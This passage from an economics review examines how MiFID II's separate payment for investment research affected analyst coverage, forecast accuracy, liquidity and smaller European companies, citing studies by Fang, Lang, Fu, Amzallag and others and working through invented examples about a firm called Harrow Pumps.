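The bank loses the most analysts, but its investors still have seven to read. The company in Turin loses none, and the one in Milan loses its only analyst. A study that averages over small companies could therefore find a modest decline even though some of them have no analysts left. Guo and Mota found that the decline was concentrated in large companies, and this example shows how that finding and brokers' complaints about small companies could both be true.

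Coverage of the Milan company may end even though it is worth more than it costs. Suppose shareholders who buy no research gain €5,000 a year from easier trading. The total benefit is then €27,500, more than the €25,000 cost, but the broker can collect only €22,500 of it. The company could keep its coverage by paying the missing €2,500 itself, which is the argument for company-sponsored research. A broker might also absorb the loss to win the company's advisory work. Chen and Wilhelm, of the University of Virginia, find in a theoretical model that fees for corporate advice reduce the underinvestment in sell-side research. But such fees also bring back the conflict of interest between analysts and investment bankers. Generative AI would instead lower the €25,000 cost.

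### Fewer analysts competing harder

Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, accept that separate payment reduces the number of analysts but argue that it improves the research that remains. Managers who pay for research themselves become choosier. When research is bundled with trading, a client might keep paying for mediocre research because the same broker executes trades well. Without the bundle, the least accurate analysts lose their customers, and the others have to work harder to keep theirs. In IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, the two economists add that large companies had "excessively high coverage levels" before MiFID II, so many of the analysts who left had been adding little. Lang, Pinto and Sul, in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, likewise expected the largest cuts at big, long-established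 and steady companies.

This argument combines the claim that the weakest analysts leave with the claim that competition makes the remaining ones more accurate. Suppose five analysts miss a company's earnings by 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 13%, an average of 7%. If the worst one leaves, the average error drops to 5.5% even though nobody has improved, and investors who already ignored her are no better informed. To show that competition raises quality, a study has to follow the same analysts before and after the rule. Guo and Mota report that the analysts who stayed became more accurate.

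Competition on quality also requires buyers to pay something close to the real cost of research, and large banks could charge less. Wadsworth writes in *Unbundling* that JP Morgan set a fixed fee of $10,000 for entry-level equity research in August 2017. That is less than twice what each client in the Milan example pays for research on one company. Wadsworth also writes that many banks subsidised their research from other business to keep clients. Oxera raises the same concern and adds that small brokers, which tend to specialise in local companies, have no comparable revenue. If managers choose a bank because its research is almost free, a good analyst at a small firm can lose business to a worse one at a large bank.

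There are also theoretical reasons why selling information might make it worse. Huang, Xiong and Yang (2019), in *Skill Acquisition and Data Sales*, model a seller who owns accurate data. Customers who trade on the data move prices, and others learn from those prices without paying, so the seller does best by making the data less precise before selling it. Information can also be scarce when it is sold together with trading. *Sale of Price Information by Exchanges* considers stock exchanges, which sell both trading and price data. Speculators pay more to trade when fewer of them have the data, so an exchange gains by charging a high price for it. Brokers, by contrast, gave research away because it brought in orders. A firm that sells both may therefore provide too much information or too little, depending on how the information affects its trading revenue.

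### Why buyers crowd onto the same information

If every report cost the same, Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning would lead managers to buy the ones other people lacked. In Veldkamp's model, producers instead compete until the price of each piece of information equals its production cost divided by the number of buyers. A report that costs €25,000 to produce sells for €5,000 if it has five buyers and €250 if it has a hundred. Investors still gain more from information that others don't have, but popular information is so much cheaper that many of them buy it anyway.

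Producers also compete to sell the most useful information, which tends to be news about one company that helps investors value several others. Veldkamp gives the example of Nordstrom, a retailer whose dividends have a correlation of 0.705 with those of Pitney Bowes, a business services provider, and 0.500 with those of Sysco, a food distributor. The correlation between Pitney Bowes's and Sysco's dividends is only 0.201.

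An investor who studies only Nordstrom will raise her estimates of both Pitney Bowes and Sysco when Nordstrom does well. Those two estimates then move together as if the companies' correlation were 0.705 × 0.500, or about 0.35, instead of 0.20. If most investors do the same, the two share prices move together more than the businesses justify, even though every investor is reasoning correctly from what she knows.

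In Veldkamp's simulated market of 20 investors and three companies, 95% of investors bought the information about Nordstrom. The correlation between the prices of the other two shares was 43% higher than if everyone had studied all three companies. When she gave every piece of information the same fixed price, investors spread out and the correlation was only 7% higher. These figures illustrate the mechanism better than they indicate its size in practice, because she chose the cost of information and the amount of noise so that most investors would buy a single signal. The evidence from real markets is indirect, since nobody can see what all investors read. She cites work by Hameed, Morck and Yeung on American data from 1984 to 2003, which found that analysts favoured companies whose results help to predict those of others. Only 18% of companies had any analysts.

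Veldkamp's model, published long before the European rule, suggests a risk in it. Under joint payment, an extra report cost the manager's own firm almost nothing, whether it was popular or obscure. Under separate payment, managers could see that popular research was cheaper. A manager might then drop the specialist report on Harrow, keep a large bank's report on the water industry, and raise or lower Harrow's valuation in line with the industry. The effect weakens if investors can afford more kinds of information. The risk therefore depends largely on whether smaller budgets lead managers to buy fewer similar reports or fewer kinds of report.

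### Whether there was too much research

The strongest recent evidence that investors spend too much on looking for information comes from *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026), which estimates the most that informed traders could gain in the American stock market. Uninformed traders lose money when prices move against them as they buy and sell. If market makers only break even, these losses equal the informed traders' gains. Kadan and Manela show that multiplying price changes by net buying over short intervals measures these losses without identifying the informed traders.

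Between 2003 and 2024, information was worth $3.5 million a year for the average stock, and the average company was worth about $10 billion. Across the whole market, information was worth 0.04% of market value a year. Investors paid roughly twelve times as much for active management, about 0.50% a year beyond the cost of holding the market.

This suggests waste, but not necessarily in brokers' research, because the 0.50% includes managers' profits, marketing and trading as well as analysis. Grossman and Stiglitz would also expect further information to bring only a small gain in a market where research has already made prices accurate, an interpretation Kadan and Manela mention. Their estimate doesn't cover the benefits to companies that Oxera describes. But traders' profits can also overstate the social value of research. A manager who sells Harrow an hour before everyone else hears the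 bad news gains at the buyer's expense, and the economy gets an accurate price only an hour sooner.

The case for overproduction is therefore convincing for the eighth or ninth analyst covering a large bank and weak for the only analyst covering a small company. Oxera similarly thinks the surplus before 2018 was mostly low-quality research on large companies, while the shortage was in research on small ones. Ending the subsidy everywhere would reduce the surplus without easing the shortage.

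### Predictions that data can test

The table shows what each account implies about the move to separate payment. Veldkamp did not discuss this rule, so her column shows what her model implies about it.

| Outcome | Guo and Mota | Oxera | Veldkamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of analysts | Falls as the weakest leave | Falls, since clients pay for less | Falls where a report has few buyers |
| Quality of research | Rises through competition | May not rise if large brokers sell below cost | No clear prediction |
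| Small companies | Little change, because they had few surplus analysts | Suffer most, and some lose all coverage | Suffer, because few buyers have to share the cost |
| Diversity of views | No clear prediction | Falls if a few very large brokers dominate | Falls, and share prices move together more |

All three accounts predict a fall in the number of analysts, so a fall doesn't show which account is right. Small companies provide a better test, as long as researchers count those that lose their last analyst as well as measuring the average change.

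Diversity is the hardest outcome to measure. Forecasts for Harrow may draw closer together because every analyst has become more accurate, or because they all rely on the same source. Their errors help show which has happened. Independent analysts tend to miss in different directions, so the average of their forecasts should be more accurate than most of them individually. If analysts share a source, they tend to be too high or too low together, and averaging does little to correct the error.

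## What separate payment did to coverage and forecast accuracy

Coverage of European companies fell after January 2018. Estimates of the fall range from about 6% to about 15%, depending on which companies and forecasts researchers count. Studies that follow individual analysts find that their forecasts became more accurate. But a test of the consensus, which is the average or median of all analysts' forecasts for a company, finds no clear change, and few people in the industry noticed an improvement in quality.

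### How far coverage fell

Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, compared European companies with American and Canadian ones from 2015 to February 2019. The average European company lost about one analyst after the rule, going from 7.19 to 6.16. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, and the mix of companies in the sample also changed. A difference-in-differences estimate that holds each company's permanent characteristics constant puts the effect at a loss of 0.44 analysts, or about 6% of the earlier level.

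Lang and colleagues counted only analysts who publish quarterly forecasts, and compared 25 European countries with the United States from 2015 through 2018. They excluded Britain because quarterly forecasts are rare there and it had introduced commission sharing agreements in 2006. Coverage fell by about 10%, or about 15% among companies that had any quarterly coverage before the rule. The 15% figure is more informative because it leaves out companies that had no coverage to lose.

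These percentages describe small numbers. The average European company in the quarterly sample had 1.82 analysts. Lang and colleagues estimated the change in ln(1 + coverage), which was −0.057, so coverage after the rule was

(1 + 1.82) × e^(−0.057) − 1 = 1.66

That is a loss of 0.16 analysts, closer to 9% than 10%. The 6% fall in the other study is a bigger loss per company because it starts from a higher number of analysts. An analyst who stopped publishing quarterly forecasts but kept publishing annual ones also counts as lost in the quarterly data. This can't fully explain the fall, because Guo and Mota used annual forecasts and found one too.

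The decline in coverage began in the last quarter of 2017, when brokers already knew what the rule would require, and lasted through 2018. American coverage showed no trend over the same years. Lang and colleagues counted that quarter as part of the period before the rule, so their estimate of the decline is probably a little low. Brexit is an unlikely explanation, because Fang and colleagues got similar results when they excluded British companies.

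### Which companies lost analysts, and which analysts left

The quarterly data partly support Guo and Mota's finding that large companies bore most of the losses. Large companies lost nearly 13% of their coverage and medium-sized ones lost 25%, while small ones had no measurable loss. Coverage also fell more for companies that were older, had steady share prices or had earnings that analysts already predicted well. Lang and colleagues had expected this pattern.

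Like Lang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found heavier losses at companies with many analysts for their size, though the two studies' summaries seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues reported that the loss was more than twice as large at small companies as at others, but they defined a small company as one with few assets for the number of analysts who follow it. A company with 15 analysts can be small in this sense.

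In an earlier draft of the same paper, Fang, Hope and colleagues (2019) counted 334 European companies that had at least one analyst in 2017 and none in 2018. Of these, 305 had only one analyst in 2017, and one had seven. The count is 238 in the 2020 version, probably because its sample leaves out more companies with missing accounts or share prices.

Neither count measures the effect of the rule, since brokers drop companies every year. European companies became 6 percentage points more likely to lose every analyst compared with all the North American companies in the 2020 sample, but only 1.2 points more likely compared with North American companies of similar size and finances. The narrower comparison is fairer, because a large American company with 20 analysts was never going to lose them all. Among the 3,142 European companies in the sample after the rule, the two estimates amount to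 roughly 190 and 40 companies. The equivalent estimate in the 2019 draft was 2.6 points. The rule left some companies without any analyst, but almost certainly fewer than 334.

In the 2019 draft, analysts who stopped covering a company had, on average, poorer forecasting records and less experience than those who carried on. Analysts with poor records were also more likely to drop companies in North America, and the rule strengthened the pattern only slightly. Relative to North America, the past-error score of analysts who dropped a European company rose by 0.011, from about 0.35. Their average experience fell by less than six months, from between nine and ten years.

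In an appendix, Fang and colleagues define the score as an analyst's distance from the consensus, not from the earnings the company later reported. Suppose the consensus for Harrow Pumps is 45p a share, one analyst forecasts 41p, and Harrow earns 42p. Her forecast was closer than the consensus, but this definition counts it as a large error. Some of the "weaker" analysts who left may therefore have been the ones who disagreed with other analysts.

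### Whether the remaining forecasts improved

In the 2020 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues kept only analysts who had forecast the same company's earnings both before and after the rule, which left 156,448 forecasts. Before the rule, the European forecasts missed by an average of 24.2% of reported earnings. After it, that error fell by 2.7 to 3.2 percentage points relative to North America, or 11% to 13% of its starting level.

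In Europe alone, the error fell by only 1.1 points. This estimated gain is larger mainly because North American forecasts got worse, by about 0.9 points after adjustment for differences between companies and analysts. The cut in US corporate tax, which took effect two days before MiFID II, may have made American earnings harder to predict that year. If it did, part of the estimated gain is due to the tax cut rather than MiFID II.

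Lang and colleagues found the same improvement using quarterly forecasts and a different measure, the error divided by the share price. They compared each analyst with that analyst's own earlier record and report that their results hold when American companies are excluded. Guo and Mota also found an improvement, so three teams found one using different forecasts and measures. Their agreement is the best evidence that the improvement was real, although its size is uncertain.

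A report with new information should move the share price, so investors' reactions offer another test. In Europe, the average move in the two days after a stock recommendation was about 2.8% before the rule and 0.3 percentage points larger after it. But when Fang and colleagues matched companies and analysts more closely, the difference from North America was no longer statistically significant. In the quarterly data, earnings forecasts moved prices more after the rule, especially those issued with many other figures, such as sales.

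Reactions to reports can grow without the research getting better. If three brokers follow Harrow instead of four, each report is more likely to contain something that investors haven't read elsewhere. Lang and colleagues also found that the days in a quarter when analysts changed their forecasts together accounted for a smaller share of total price movement than before, so the remaining analysts did not make up for those who had left.

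### Better analysts or harder work

In the earlier example of five analysts, the average error fell from 7% to 5.5% when the worst one left. If the remaining four then each reduce their errors by a tenth, the average drops to 4.95%. A study of averages would show the total gain of 2.05 percentage points, but not how much came from the departure (1.5 points) and how much from the other analysts' effort (0.55 points).

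All three studies compared analysts with their own past and found that those who stayed improved, so departures are not the whole explanation. But the analysts who stayed were not a random group. If brokers kept the people they expected to improve, the effect of good selection would look like extra effort. If they kept people whose recent forecasts had been accurate by luck, those analysts' accuracy would tend to fall afterward, which would hide some of the effect of real effort.

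Earlier research pointed to the opposite result. Hong and Kacperczyk studied broker mergers, which typically left a company with one fewer analyst covering it, and found that the remaining forecasts became more optimistic. The usual explanation is weaker competition. Fang and colleagues argue that MiFID II was different because demand for research shrank along with supply. Fund managers want as much research after a merger as before, with fewer places to get it, whereas after MiFID II took effect in 2018, analysts were competing for smaller budgets.

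There is some direct evidence of greater effort. Lang and colleagues found that analysts forecast about 12% more items besides earnings per share, took longer to publish after a company's results, and were more likely to include a recommendation and to change it. The study also found that each analyst followed fewer companies, which would leave more time for each. But in the data of Fang and colleagues, the average number of companies per European analyst rose from 12.7 to 14.0, a before-and-after change with no comparison group. Both findings could be true if analysts kept their full lists of companies but stopped making quarterly forecasts for some of them. That would weaken the evidence that they focused more on each company.

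Solonaru and Tornea (2020), in *You get what you pay for!*, tried to put numbers on the two explanations. Their student paper uses monthly data on companies in 25 European countries from 2006 to 2019 and a mediation model, which splits an effect into a part that works through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is coverage:

coverage = *a*₁ + *b*₁(after) + controls

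error = *a*₂ + *b*₀(after) + *b*₂(coverage) + controls

The product *b*₁ × *b*₂ is the change in error that occurs through coverage, and *b*₀ is the remaining change. Solonaru and Tornea attribute 47% of the fall in error to lower coverage, which they interpret as weaker analysts leaving, and 53% to the rule's direct effect, which they interpret as the remaining analysts trying harder.

This split deserves little weight. The model has no comparison group, so *b*₀ includes anything that made earnings easier to predict after January 2018. The earlier period includes the financial crisis, when forecasting was unusually hard. The model also includes the number of analysts but not which ones left. Lower coverage reduces errors only if *b*₂ is positive, meaning that the consensus gets worse as analysts are added. That could be because weak analysts crowd into well-covered companies, or because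 of some other feature of those companies that the controls miss. Solonaru and Tornea again found lower errors in a separate test with American companies as the comparison group, but that test does not divide the gain between the two causes.

A third explanation is that analysts lowered their initial forecasts, which are usually too high. After the rule, European analysts cut their earnings forecasts more often, raised them less often and issued more "buy" recommendations. Lang and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to please executives, who like a favourable rating and an earnings forecast they can beat. In Solonaru and Tornea's data, the consensus exceeded reported earnings by 18% on average, so lower forecasts would often be more accurate.

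Suppose Harrow's analyst trims her forecast from 45p to 41p as a favour to the company, which then earns 42p. Her error falls from 3p to 1p, although she understands the pump business no better. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement in accuracy came from favours like this. The evidence on ratings is also mixed. The 2019 draft by Fang and colleagues shows the share of "sell" and "hold" ratings rising by 4 percentage points relative to North America. That result covers all ratings in force each month, whereas the finding of more "buy" ratings comes from ratings issued with quarterly forecasts.

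### Why the consensus and the industry showed no improvement

In the 2019 draft, Fang and colleagues tested the consensus instead of individual forecasts and found no significant change in its error or in how much analysts disagreed. Individual forecasts could still have improved. In the table, five analysts forecast Harrow's earnings in two different years, and Harrow earns 42p in both.

| Forecast for Harrow (invented figures) | Before | After |
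|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 36p | 39p |
| Analyst B | 40p | 41p |
| Analyst C | 43p | 43p |
| Analyst D | 46p | 45p |
| Analyst E | 50p | 47p |
| Average individual error | 4.2p | 2.6p |
| Consensus (average and median) | 43p | 43p |
| Error of the consensus | 1p | 1p |

Four of the five analysts have improved, but the consensus is no better because their errors had already mostly cancelled out. The improvement still helps an investor who reads only one broker.

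The consensus test was also too imprecise to show whether there was a change. Its estimate was −0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could not have reliably detected a gain of 2.7 points, the size the same team later found for individual analysts.

Fang and colleagues had used the consensus because researchers can't follow an analyst whose name is hidden. In September 2018 Thomson Reuters, which owned the main database of analysts' forecasts, announced that it would hide the names of contributors at 88 firms. It also removed the Swiss bank UBS's individual forecasts, a decision it linked to MiFID II. The consensus figures still included all of these firms, so the tests of individual accuracy and the tests of the consensus don't cover quite the same analysts. If the brokers whose analysts' names were hidden were better or worse than the rest, the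 individual results would not hold for the whole market.

The CFA Institute surveyed the industry in December 2018 and received responses from 449 firms in 25 European countries. According to Solonaru and Tornea's summary, buy-side respondents generally saw no change in research quality, while 44% of sell-side respondents thought it had fallen. Fewer than 10% on either side thought it had improved.

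The rule had cut sell-side respondents' income, so they may have expected quality to fall too. Buy-side respondents had less reason to complain, but they didn't notice an improvement either. A drop in average error from 24% to 23% of earnings is hard to notice, particularly for managers who already ignored the worst analysts. Buy-side respondents would also have been judging everything they got from a broker, including phone calls and meetings, not just the earnings forecast.

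Solonaru and Tornea found that large companies, which had about 24 analysts each, lost between three and four of them after the rule, yet most respondents thought that coverage of these companies had not changed. Few readers would have noticed the loss with 20 analysts left. About half of the respondents noticed lower coverage of small and medium-sized companies, where one departure is more obvious.

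Some of the remaining differences come from the dates each study covers. Solonaru and Tornea's simple before-and-after estimate is a 24% fall in coverage, far larger than the other estimates, because their earlier period starts in 2006 and includes the long decline that began before the rule. The survey and the studies of individual accuracy differ even though both describe the first year. They measured different things, so both can be right.

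The first year may also be unrepresentative, because brokers and managers were still negotiating prices and analysts who feared for their jobs may have worked at a pace they couldn't sustain. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the market may settle differently once everyone has adjusted.

### What accuracy leaves out

Managers don't buy research mainly for its earnings forecasts. Fang and colleagues cite a survey in which 344 buy-side analysts at 181 investment firms said they found sell-side analysts useful for their industry knowledge and for access to companies' executives. Access mattered most to smaller investment firms. If an analyst stopped arranging for managers to meet Harrow's finance director, the managers would lose something valuable, but the analyst's forecasts would be no less accurate.

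Access to executives may even have become harder to separate from bias. The evidence on "buy" ratings and easily beaten forecasts suggests that analysts need executives' goodwill more than before. If so, their clients may get better meetings but less candid reports, and error statistics would not measure either effect.

Industry knowledge is difficult to measure, but one rough indicator is whether analysts add a view on the whole industry to their recommendation on a share. Only about 6% of recommendations in the 2020 sample included one, and Fang and colleagues found that this proportion rose in Europe relative to North America. They take this as a sign that analysts were giving clients more of what they wanted. However, an industry rating can be a single word, so it is a weak measure of depth. The number of items in a forecast is also a weak measure, because a broker can add a line for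 depreciation without thinking harder about it, although Lang and colleagues point out that this would not explain the gain in accuracy.

The accuracy results also leave out the value of timely research. Analysts took longer to publish after the rule. The studies adjust for how far ahead each forecast looks, so the delay alone does not explain the gain in accuracy. But a portfolio manager who has to decide about Harrow on the morning of its results may prefer a decent report that day to an excellent one the following week.

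Some of the lost research may have moved in-house, where coverage statistics don't count it. In the CFA Institute survey, 57% of respondents said they were getting less research from the sell side and 34% said they were using more of their own. Fang and colleagues compared lists of buy-side staff from June 2017 and April 2019 and found that European managers had increased their in-house analysts by about 5% relative to North American managers of similar size, though the statistical support is weak. Buy-side analysts also became more active on European companies' results calls, and those who took part asked roughly one more question each. A manager with its own analyst may be as well informed as before, but outsiders can't read the analyst's work or check its accuracy.

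Original ideas are the hardest to measure, because analysts can keep their forecast errors low by copying the company's guidance. The best test is whether the ideas make money. In the 2019 draft, Fang and colleagues compared the returns on shares that analysts rated "buy" with those on other shares the analysts rated. The gap improved in Europe relative to North America, by 1.3 percentage points for three-month returns and 2.4 for six-month returns. This suggests that recommendations became more useful, but the result comes from a single year, and the researchers didn't yet have the data to calculate the usual twelve-month returns.

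## What separate payment did to trading, prices and smaller companies

Having fewer analysts would matter to the wider economy if it made shares harder to trade, prices less accurate or money harder to raise. In *The impact of MiFID II on SME and fixed income investment research* (2020), a study for the European Commission, Risk Control Limited describes how the rule could reduce coverage, and how lower coverage could then raise trading costs or worsen financing terms. It considers each of these links debatable. Fang and colleagues and Lang and colleagues both found signs that European shares became less liquid after January 2018. The most detailed study of the link between coverage and trading comes from London.

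### London's two share markets

*Research unbundling and market liquidity* (Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) compares 567 companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market with 565 on AIM, the exchange's more lightly regulated market for smaller companies. It excludes financial firms and any company that joined, left or switched markets between 2015 and 2020.

| | Main Market, 2015–2017 | Main Market, 2018–2020 | AIM, 2015–2017 | AIM, 2018–2020 |
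|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts per company | 9.58 | 8.39 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Companies with no analyst | 129 | 141 | 289 | 297 |
| Relative spread | 0.329 | 0.400 | 0.741 | 0.709 |
| Amihud ratio | 0.184 | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.289 |
| Roll measure | 0.650 | 0.848 | 1.086 | 1.212 |

The paper's introduction puts the Main Market averages at 9.1 and 8.0 analysts, but either pair of figures gives a fall of about 12%. The relative spread is the bid-ask spread divided by the midpoint of the two prices. The Roll measure estimates trading costs from daily returns *r*:

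Roll = √(−cov(*r*ₜ, *r*ₜ₋₁))

When trades alternate between the buyers' price and the sellers' price, a small rise tends to follow a small fall, and a wider gap between the two prices makes the pattern stronger. On all three measures, a higher number means a less liquid share.

Main Market shares became less liquid on every measure, and their spreads widened by 21%. On AIM, spreads and the Amihud ratio improved, but the Roll measure got worse. After adjusting for differences between companies and years, Fu and colleagues estimate that AIM spreads narrowed by 12% relative to the Main Market. Part of that relative narrowing reflects the wider spreads on the Main Market.

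Among companies worth less than £200 million, analyst coverage did not fall significantly overall, but companies on AIM gained 0.68 analysts relative to similar-sized companies on the Main Market. AIM coverage rose by only about 0.1 analysts, so most of the difference must come from losses on the Main Market.

Fu and colleagues offer two reasons why AIM held up. First, some analysts moved to where there was less competition. Between 2018 and 2020, 173 switched from Main Market companies to AIM ones and 76 went the other way. Second, AIM companies must retain a nominated adviser, a firm that vouches for their suitability to the exchange and guides them through its rules. About three-quarters use the same firm as their broker, and 52% had research from their adviser. Ru Xie, a co-author of the paper, suggests in the University of Bath's *Better off bundled?* that the advisers may have mattered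 more than the movement of analysts.

The London study shows that coverage and liquidity worsened in the same market over the same years, but it is much weaker evidence that one caused the other. Fu and colleagues say their design is not difference-in-differences, because the rule applied to both markets. They announce a test of whether lost coverage caused the change in liquidity but report no results from it. They also repeat the comparison after matching AIM companies with similar ones on the Main Market. The matched sample has 5,589 yearly observations of coverage, against 5,593 in the original, so matching seems to have excluded almost no companies.

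### Smaller companies across Europe

Analyst coverage of smaller companies was stable across the EU and Britain, not just on AIM. Amzallag and colleagues studied 5,727 companies there from 2015 to 2019. Large companies lost about one analyst each after the rule, while small and medium-sized ones had about 1.5 both before and after it, almost exactly the AIM figures. Two-thirds of these smaller companies had their headquarters outside Britain, where few companies have an AIM adviser. Nominated advisers may therefore explain less of AIM's stable coverage than the London study suggests. A simpler explanation is that a company with one or two analysts has few to lose.

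Amzallag and colleagues found no material evidence that the rule had harmed smaller companies relative to larger ones. Companies of every size became more likely to lose all their analysts. About 270 did in 2019, up from 140 in 2017, and small and medium-sized companies made up roughly 55% of the total in both years. In an earlier article, Amzallag and colleagues describe these losses as continuing a long-term trend. But in early 2019 more companies lost coverage than gained it, for the first time since their data on gains and losses began in 2009. Many research contracts may have come up for renewal only once a year, which would have delayed the rule's effect, so studies that end in 2018 may have missed part of it.

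Their evidence on trading is mixed. Spreads widened for all companies after January 2018, but more for smaller ones. The Amihud ratio did not change significantly, and turnover rose, especially in smaller companies' shares. The cost of new debt fell by about 0.66 percentage points for large companies and 0.49 for smaller ones, probably for reasons largely unrelated to analysts.

Risk Control Limited found that coverage and the number of reports fell below their existing trends in 2018 in much of Europe, but some of the decline for smaller companies was cyclical. Investors who specialise in these companies said that brokers let go of small-company analysts first in a falling market. Trading was thin and share issues were few in 2018, and the decline for smaller companies shrank once the study allowed for both. A fall of about 10% remained for medium-sized and large companies. The adjustment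 is difficult because research also encourages trading, and Risk Control Limited warns that its way of separating the effect of trading on research from the effect of research on trading is open to question.

It surveyed 55 companies about liquidity but did not measure it. 64% thought MiFID II had made smaller companies' shares less liquid in general, and 42% thought it had made their own shares less liquid. Only 25% said their own access to finance had worsened. The lower figures are probably the better guide, because companies know more about their own shares than about other companies' shares.

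The three studies also use different definitions of a small company:

| Study | What counts as small | Coverage of small companies | Their liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Worth less than £200m | No significant fall overall, better on AIM than on the Main Market | Worse overall, better on AIM than on the Main Market |
| Amzallag and colleagues | Under 250 staff, with assets up to €43m or turnover up to €50m | About the same | Wider spreads, unchanged Amihud ratio, higher turnover |
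| Risk Control Limited | Worth less than €1bn | Below trend in 2018, partly for cyclical reasons | Opinions only |

Harrow Pumps, with revenue of £500 million and a market value of £525 million, would count as small in the Risk Control study and large in the other two, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Coverage held up for very small companies, most of which had little to begin with, and fell for large ones. The evidence is least consistent for companies in between, like Harrow, which have a handful of analysts.

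### What else changed in January 2018

MiFID II changed the rules on trading on the same day as the rules on research. One change made the minimum tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move, depend on a share's price and how actively investors trade it. *Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation* (Derksen, Kleijn and de Vilder, 2020) examined shares in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of 600 European companies. Tick sizes rose substantially for 179 of the shares, fell substantially for 144 and stayed much the same for 220.

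Suppose investors quote Harrow's shares at 524p and 525p, and the tick size rises from 1p to 2p. The spread must then double to at least 2p, even if no analyst has stopped covering the company. More orders will also queue at each price, because traders have fewer prices to choose from. Derksen and colleagues found this pattern, and in their data larger ticks made all but very large orders more expensive during the day.

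Amzallag and colleagues found wider spreads but an unchanged Amihud ratio. A rise in tick sizes is a possible explanation, but many tick sizes fell, and the index leaves out the smallest companies. Fu and colleagues list no control for tick size. The new minimum tick sizes could have affected AIM and the Main Market differently, since AIM shares trade less actively.

MiFID II also limited trading in dark pools, private venues that don't display orders in advance. No more than 8% of the trading in a share may take place in them, and no more than 4% in any one. Derksen and colleagues found no sign that these limits moved trading onto the public exchanges. But a growing share of trading moved into closing auctions, in which an exchange collects orders at the end of the day and executes them at a single price. If investors who used to trade at midday now wait for the auction, daytime spreads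 could widen for a reason unrelated to research.

Comparing Europe with America doesn't solve the problem, because these changes, like the payment rule, applied only to the European companies. In 2018, America also ended an experiment with larger tick sizes for less liquid shares. That may have narrowed spreads for the American companies and made Europe look worse. Risk Control Limited objects to the comparison because the two economies were at different stages of the business cycle.

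Fu and colleagues have some evidence that points more directly to research. They split the daily changes in each share's liquidity into a part that follows the whole market and a part specific to the company. The company-specific part became more erratic for large Main Market companies and steadier on AIM, while the market-wide part did not change significantly. Analysts who write about individual companies would plausibly affect the company-specific part, but so would tick sizes, which also vary from share to share.

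### Whether prices became less accurate

A share can become more expensive to trade while its price stays accurate. If Harrow loses a contract worth 20p a share, its quotes might go from 524p and 526p to 502p and 508p within a minute. The spread has tripled, but the midpoint has fallen by 20p, the value of the lost contract. A share can also be cheap to trade all day while its price fails to reflect the news.

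Testing price efficiency therefore requires different data. Researchers could measure how much of the price reaction to a company's results comes after the first day. If that share rose from 10% to 25%, prices would have become slower to reflect news. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Amzallag and colleagues ran such a test. Lang and colleagues found that analysts' revisions accounted for less of the total price movement. This suggests that research contributed less to prices, but investors may have learned the same facts elsewhere. The Grossman–Stiglitz prediction that more expensive research makes prices less accurate is still largely untested for this rule.

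Derksen and colleagues found that closing prices became more efficient after MiFID II. Before 2018, a large price move in the closing auction tended to reverse the next day, which suggests that the closing price had been wrong. After MiFID II, these reversals disappeared. They suggest that the stricter duty to prove best execution may have brought more orders into the auctions. That duty has no obvious connection with research, but someone who simply compared closing prices before and after MiFID II could easily mistake the improvement for an effect of the payment rule.

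### When brokers close for their own reasons

Broker closures and mergers provide a cleaner test of how analysts affect the companies they cover. When a broker shuts its research department, every company it covered loses an analyst, usually for reasons unrelated to that company's prospects. Researchers can then compare those companies with similar ones that kept all their analysts. Risk Control Limited summarises a study of this kind by the economists Derrien and Kecskés, who found that losing one analyst reduced a company's investment by 1.9% of its total assets and its financing by 2.0%. For a company with £400 million of assets, that is £7.6 million less investment, a large drop for losing one analyst.

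Results from broker closures may not carry over to MiFID II. A broker that closes drops good and bad analysts alike, whereas the loss of analysts in Europe was concentrated in companies that had many, where losing one should matter little. On the other hand, another broker may take over the coverage after a closure, which was less likely in Europe because demand for research had fallen.

Researchers have also used the same broker closures to study one outcome after another, and each new test is another chance to find a pattern that isn't there. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to re-analyse 324 papers based on 13 events reused in this way, including 36 papers on broker closures and mergers. The agents rebuilt each paper's data and tried to reproduce its main result. They then listed the choices a careful researcher could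 have made differently, such as which companies to include or how to define the outcome, and re-estimated the result under every combination of the most important choices. The median paper had 192 combinations.

On average, a published result kept its direction and remained statistically significant in 25% of the combinations. It kept its direction, significant or not, in 68%. For individual events, including broker closures, the average share that kept both direction and significance ranged from 14% to 43%.

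Results also became weaker further from the original event. Direct effects survived in 65% of combinations, effects one step removed in 26%, and more distant effects in 22%. By this reasoning, a broker closure affects coverage directly, liquidity one step removed, and corporate investment more distantly, so the most striking claims about analysts are among the least secure. However, the figure for direct effects comes from only eight papers, and the other two figures differ only slightly.

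The original findings may still be right despite the low survival rates. Gao and Xiao point out that a true effect can lose significance when a different method adds noise. For 14 of the 36 broker-closure papers, the agents had to replace at least one original data source. Still, the exact size of any one estimate, including the 1.9%, deserves little confidence.

### Substitutes for lost coverage

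A fund manager that loses a broker's research on a company can hire its own analyst. Some managers that Risk Control Limited interviewed had done so, but large Nordic managers that had expected to need more analysts found they didn't. Few firms had much capacity to cover small companies, and 82% had at most ten in-house analysts doing so. In-house research could even widen bid-ask spreads, because anyone quoting a price has to allow for the risk that the other side knows more.

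Companies can also tell investors more themselves. In the same survey, 69% had increased their direct contact with investors since MiFID II, and 26% had put more information on their websites. Of those that expanded their websites, only 21% cited a fall in the number of analysts, while 57% said investors expected it. Direct contact takes time and money, and 44% said investor relations had become more expensive. Some smaller continental companies cancelled trips to meet foreign investors because brokers could now introduce them to fewer managers.

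Some evidence suggests that such efforts work. Bushee and Miller followed 210 small and medium-sized companies that stepped up their investor relations and found that they gained analysts, press attention and institutional shareholders. But companies may choose to do this when they have good news, which would exaggerate the benefit. A company's own account of its prospects also can't replace an outsider's.

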